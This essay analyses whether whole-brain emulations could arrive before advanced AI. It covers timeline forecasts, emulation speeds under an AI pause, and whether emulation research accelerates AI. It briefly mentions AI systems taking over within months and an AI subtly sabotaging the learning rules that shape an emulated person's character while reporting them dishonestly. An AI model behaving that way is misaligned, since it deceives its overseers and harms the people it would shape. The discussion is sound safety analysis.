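Davidad's date is optimistic. He said his 2023 plan might produce human uploads "before 2040, maybe even faster, given unlimited funding". Participants in *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?* discussed a price of about $500 billion over 15 years. Nobody has come close to providing that. According to the 2026 memo, spending on emulation is in the low tens of millions of dollars a year, and the field employs fewer than 500 people. A 15-year project that began in 2027 would finish in 2042.

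Schons, who led the 2025 survey of the field, gave a later date in an essay for Asimov Press. If researchers first succeed with a brain of under a million neurons, Schons expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions, though the human one could take another 20 to 50 years. Schons doubts that AI will shorten these timelines much, because the work consists of dozens of interdependent steps, many of which involve handling tissue, where chemistry limits the speed. In the guide to the field, Schons writes that recording a whole mouse brain at the level of single cells may not happen until late this century, if at all.

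According to the memo, Schons seems to be describing a frozen emulation of a generic human brain. The alignment proposals need an emulation of a particular person, and it must be able to learn, so it would presumably arrive later.

### Forecasts for AI

AI forecasts have moved sharply in the other direction. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

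Lifland and colleagues' main evidence comes from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. They calculate that AI has therefore sped up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, the chance of reaching that speedup by November 2026 was under 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model.

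Others expect it slightly later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, gives a somewhat less than 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and would be surprised but not shocked to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. Mowshowitz also reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

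| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI that replaces the best human researchers | Probably 2027 |
| Mowshowitz | The same | 2027, at somewhat under 50% |
| Sentinel | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |
| Patel | Superintelligence | By 2030 |
| Davidad | Human uploads, with unlimited funding | Before 2040 |
| Schons | First human emulation | Late 2040s, possibly decades later |

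Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR's finding concerns only the automation of AI research. People with longer timelines mostly accept that AI will automate AI research. They doubt the next step, to AI that beats experts in every field, because it may require data from other fields, which developers can collect only slowly. METR has no evidence on that step. Tadepalli also thinks that more computing power for experiments probably explains part of Anthropic's acceleration.

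The forecasts are also unstable, and recent changes could reverse. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since*, Lifland's median date for AGI moves from 2033 as of July 2025 to the start of 2035 as of January 2026. Ten months later, Lifland was among those who gave at least a 35% chance that something at least as capable would exist before 2028.

Even if it did, and the January forecast was right after all, AGI would still arrive several years before davidad's date, which assumes funding that nobody has offered. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that nearly everyone had expected too little, superforecasters most of all. AI progress would have to stall for a decade or more for emulation to come first without AI's help.

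### Why AI would probably come first anyway

The usual objection to fast emulations is that by the time anyone has computers that can run them much faster than a living brain, somebody else should be able to run AI beyond the human level on the same machines. An emulation is a program with human abilities, and the brain is unlikely to be the best such program a computer could run. Evolution had to build it out of slow cells, and much of its activity has nothing to do with abstract thought.

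The weak point of this argument is that people can have a powerful enough computer without knowing what program to write. People who expected emulation to come first used to rely on this. Emulating a brain requires good models of cells, a detailed scan and a big computer, but not an understanding of how intelligence arises from the cells. If intelligence had turned out to be very hard to engineer, copying a brain might have been the shortcut.

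Betting that fast emulations would arrive in time was reasonable in 2010, but the bet has mostly failed. By the memo's estimate, the world's AI chips at the end of 2026 have enough memory for about 2,000 emulations at near human speed. None is running, because nobody has the scans or the learning rules. Meanwhile, AI developers have found programs that do research on the same chips. The case against the bet is stronger for the speeds in the original proposals, because a 100× emulation needs a purpose-built machine that doesn't exist, and AI developers would want that machine as soon as anyone could make it.

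### Having AI build the emulations

Yudkowsky's version on Arbital accepts the objection that AI would come first, and has a limited AI build the emulations. That leaves open how capable the AI has to be and how long the work would take.

Davidad ranked the steps by how soon AI could speed them up. Tracing neurons through images came first, and deep learning has been doing that since 2017. Modelling a nervous system's activity from its wiring came second, followed by smarter imaging that gets more data from less light, and then engineering the microscopes. Planning the microscopes' manufacture and managing their breakdowns and repairs came last. He thought this would take an AI nearly capable of maintaining a fleet of robots without human help. People could run the factories in the meantime, so a limited AI might still be enough. But some of the hardest work is deciding what to do when a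 simulation disagrees with the living tissue. Sandberg pointed out that the fault could be in the simulator, the scan or the biological data, or the team could be missing something nobody has thought to measure.

The memo considers how fast the work could go if a superintelligent AI did all the thinking. The remaining steps are physical, and most have to happen in order.

| Step | Time | What sets the pace |
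|---|---|---|
| Work out how neurons change as they learn | 3 to 12 months | Lab-grown neurons take 1 to 3 months to mature, and the work needs at least two batches |
| Emulate a mouse and compare it with living mice | 2 to 4 months | Scanning takes weeks, and each mistake adds weeks or months |
| Scan one human brain and build the emulation | 2 to 4 months | Preparing the tissue takes several weeks however many machines there are |

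These add up to 7 to 20 months. The author considers about six months very optimistic and thinks more than a year is more realistic. A careful team might also want to emulate a monkey before killing a person to scan them.

More money would shorten only the scan. The brain divides into about 1.2 million blocks of one cubic millimeter, and each takes four or five days to cut, set in gel, swell, stain and image. Processing all of them in a year takes about 16,000 microscopes and 1,000 to 2,000 workers, and doing it in three months takes about four times as many of both.

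A clever enough AI might shorten the first step by simulating synapses molecule by molecule instead of growing neurons. With today's methods, one simulated measurement would cost between $20,000 and $2 million, compared with $30 to $100 for a real one. Nobody knows how many measurements the team would need. A million real ones would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Simulation has more room to improve, because an AI can invent better algorithms but can't make neurons grow faster. Even with better simulations, the team would want at least one batch of real neurons to check the results.

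The timetable probably leaves too little time for testing. Watching a new emulation for one subjective year adds 73 days at 5× speed, and if the team found a problem at the end, they would have to fix the learning rules and start again.

A year is a long time to wait if AI is advancing as fast as the forecasts suggest. Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. Without an agreement to stop, the team's rivals would spend the year improving their AI, and the team would be under pressure to do the same.

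### The speed that a pause requires

Emulations therefore matter most if AI development pauses. Lifland and colleagues want companies to pause or substantially slow down, ideally with an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Christiano wants a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape.

Suppose the pause lasts *P* years and building the emulations takes the first *L* of them. If the problem needs *Y* subjective years of work that must be done in order, the emulations have to run at

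*s* = *Y* ÷ (*P* − *L*)

A five-year pause with a one-year build leaves four years for research, so completing a century of work requires a speed of 100 ÷ 4 = 25×. At 5×, each emulated researcher gets only 20 subjective years. The table keeps the one-year build and varies the length of the pause.

| Length of pause | Speed needed for 100 subjective years | Subjective years at 5× | Years available to a living researcher |
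|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 100× | 5 | 2 |
| 3 years | 50× | 10 | 3 |
| 5 years | 25× | 20 | 5 |
| 11 years | 10× | 50 | 11 |
| 21 years | 5× | 100 | 21 |
| 51 years | 2× | 250 | 51 |

A long pause reduces the need for emulations as well as the need for speed. Thousands of living researchers can start on the first day, without waiting for emulations to be built, and they can finish the work themselves if its longest chain of dependent steps takes less time than the pause. At 5×, emulations are decisive in a five-year pause only if that chain would take living researchers between 5 and 20 years, because living researchers could finish a shorter chain themselves and emulations would run out of time on a longer one. In an 11-year pause, the range is 11 to 50 years. Slow emulations therefore become useful for a wider range of problems as the pause gets longer, but only if governments can sustain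 a pause of a decade or more.

A long pause would also give living researchers time to run slow experiments and a younger generation of critics time to emerge. Fast emulations cannot speed up either process.

When the pause is short, the required speed depends heavily on how long the emulations take to build. In a five-year pause, they would have to run at 50× if building them takes three years and at 100× if it takes four. If it takes five years or more, the pause ends before they can do any work.

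The one-year figure assumes that a superintelligent AI does the neuroscience. But Lifland and colleagues propose pausing before a superhuman AI researcher exists, because they think companies are not on track to align one. With today's AI, the project might take closer to the 15 years that davidad's group discussed, or perhaps fewer with good assistants. If it took 15 years, a century of thought at 5× would add another 20, so the pause would have to last 35 years. Even at 10,000×, it would have to last just over 15 years.

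A pause in AI development would help emulations most if it began late, after AI can work out how neurons learn but before anyone builds an AI that its developers can't control. The team building the emulations would then have to trust the AI that worked out the learning rules to report them honestly, and those rules largely determine what sort of person the emulation would be. The team might be able to check the rules against living mice, but subtle sabotage of a human's character would be hard to detect this way.

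### If nobody knows how long the pause will last

A government planning a five-year pause can't be sure of getting five years. The memo makes the crude but useful assumption that a pause has the same chance of collapsing every month. If the average pause lasts five years, the chance that it survives for *t* years is *e*^(−*t*/5). The table applies this formula to a century of work after a one-year build.

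| Speed | Years from the start of the pause to the end of the work | Chance that the pause lasts that long |
|---|---|---|
| 5× | 21 | 1.5% |
| 25× | 5 | 37% |
| 100× | 2 | 67% |
| 10,000× | About 1 | 82% |

At 100×, building the emulations already takes half the total time, so running them faster adds little. The table understates how useful slow emulations could be, since they might produce valuable results before the century is up.

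The author uses the same assumption to ask what it is worth to spend money on emulation now, so that emulations arrive a little earlier in a future pause. Let *T* be the build time in months, Δ (delta) the number of months saved, and *h* the chance per month that the pause collapses. Arriving early helps only if the pause would have ended in the gap between the earlier and later dates. The chance of that is approximately

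*h* × Δ × *e*^(−*hT*)

If *h* is very small, the pause survives either way and nothing is gained. If *h* is large, the pause has collapsed before either date. The gain is greatest when *h* = 1 ÷ *T*, meaning that the average pause lasts exactly as long as the build, and there it equals

Δ ÷ (*eT*)

where *e* is about 2.718. The author estimates that $100 million spent before AGI would save about 0.3 months of a 12-month build, so the gain is at most 0.3 ÷ (2.718 × 12), or 0.9%. Since the pause is unlikely to have exactly the best length, the author uses 0.3%.

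The 0.3-month estimate hardly depends on when AGI arrives. If AGI is ten years away, the whole field's work until then might save two months, and $100 million would be about 15% of the field's funding. If AGI is three years away, the field's work would save only half a month, but $100 million would be half of the funding. The author thinks a powerful AI would quickly rediscover most of what people learn about the brain before AGI.

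To turn this into a reduction in risk, the author gives a 10% chance that emulations are useful in principle and a 10% chance that a pause is then politically possible. In that 1% of cases, the author assumes that having emulations before the pause ends cuts the risk of an existential catastrophe by 10 percentage points, and calls this figure generous. Multiplying 1% by 10% by 0.3% gives a reduction of three in a million for $100 million. The probabilities are guesses, and if a pause were ten times as likely, the reduction would be about ten times as large.

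The formula also leaves out how long the emulations need to work once they exist. If they need another 20 calendar years at 5× speed, the pause has to last 252 months, and saving 0.3 months raises the chance of finishing by at most 0.04%. Early research helps more if the pause begins before AGI. Saving a year on a 15-year build could then raise the chance by up to 2.5%. It is doubtful that $100 million could buy a year, but the memo's estimate of a few days or weeks applies only if a powerful AI does most of the work.

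The better argument for emulation research is that it could be a fallback. Mowshowitz warns against plans that need more time than AI may allow, and equally against plans that have no fallback if the crucial events don't come in 2027. Emulation is no use as the main plan for the next few years, but it might have some value if AI progress stalls or if governments stop it early and keep it stopped.

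### Whether emulation research speeds up AI

Research on emulation could also make AI arrive sooner. Critics argue that nobody can build a complete emulation without first building partial ones, such as an accurate model of how a single neuron learns or of a small piece of cortex, and that AI companies would use whatever helped in their own systems. One critic thinks that solving nearly all of the problem would be very good for humanity but solving 5 to 95% of it would be quite bad, and that a project that makes real progress is much more likely to stop somewhere in the middle.

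Filling gaps with machine learning makes this worse. If a team doesn't know how some cells behave, it can train that part of the model until the whole model works. The result may be more capable but less like the person, and the team will have shown AI companies how to make a useful hybrid. Some companies are already interested in brain data. According to the same critic, Flourish, a company with $500 million in funding, is looking for the brain's "core algorithm".

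A project could try to keep its results secret, but secrecy would have to hold for years among thousands of staff. It could try to copy the brain without understanding it, but that would work only with a scan far more detailed than anyone can make, so in practice a team has to build and test small models. It could also leave out the learning rules, which are probably the most valuable part to an AI company, but then the emulation would be unable to learn.

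The memo's author thinks the effect is tiny. The estimate multiplies the share of AI progress that comes from neuroscience by the project's share of relevant neuroscience spending:

3% × 7% = 0.21%

A $100 million investment would bring AI forward by about 0.8 days, or roughly one day, for each year of AI progress, with a range from 0.2 to 4 days. This assumes that neuroscience accounts for 3% of AI progress, an average that allows for a small chance of a large effect. The author's most likely value is zero. Most of the big advances in deep learning owe little to neuroscience, and the recent ones almost nothing. The author also considers a scenario in which each decade has a 20% chance of a discovery about the brain that saves five years of AI research. Neuroscience would then account for about 10% of progress, and the investment would bring AI forward by two or three days for each year of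 progress.

The critic replies that AI developers have taken little from brain research so far because the field hasn't got very far, and that a project close to success would give them much more to take. That is a fair objection to using history as a guide, and it means the estimate is too low for the kind of project that could produce emulations in time. But the objection depends on brain research getting that far before AI companies stop needing it. If AI can replace the best researchers by 2030, an emulation project will have little left to speed up.

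On the memo's figures, the research brings emulations forward by 0.3 months, or about nine days, which matters only in the 1% of cases with a useful emulation and a pause, but it brings AI forward by a day in every case. A day of earlier emulations isn't worth the same as a day of earlier AI, so this doesn't show that the research does net harm. Still, the benefit is small enough that the harm from speeding up AI by a day isn't obviously negligible in comparison.

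Some people who worry that this research could help AI companies would fund brain scanning and avoid work on how neurons learn, since a wiring map seems less useful to those companies than a learning rule. Even the critic finds this a little persuasive. But more money can speed up scanning later, while everything else in the memo's timetable depends on the learning rules. Scanning is therefore the safest research to fund now, but also the least likely to make emulations arrive sooner.
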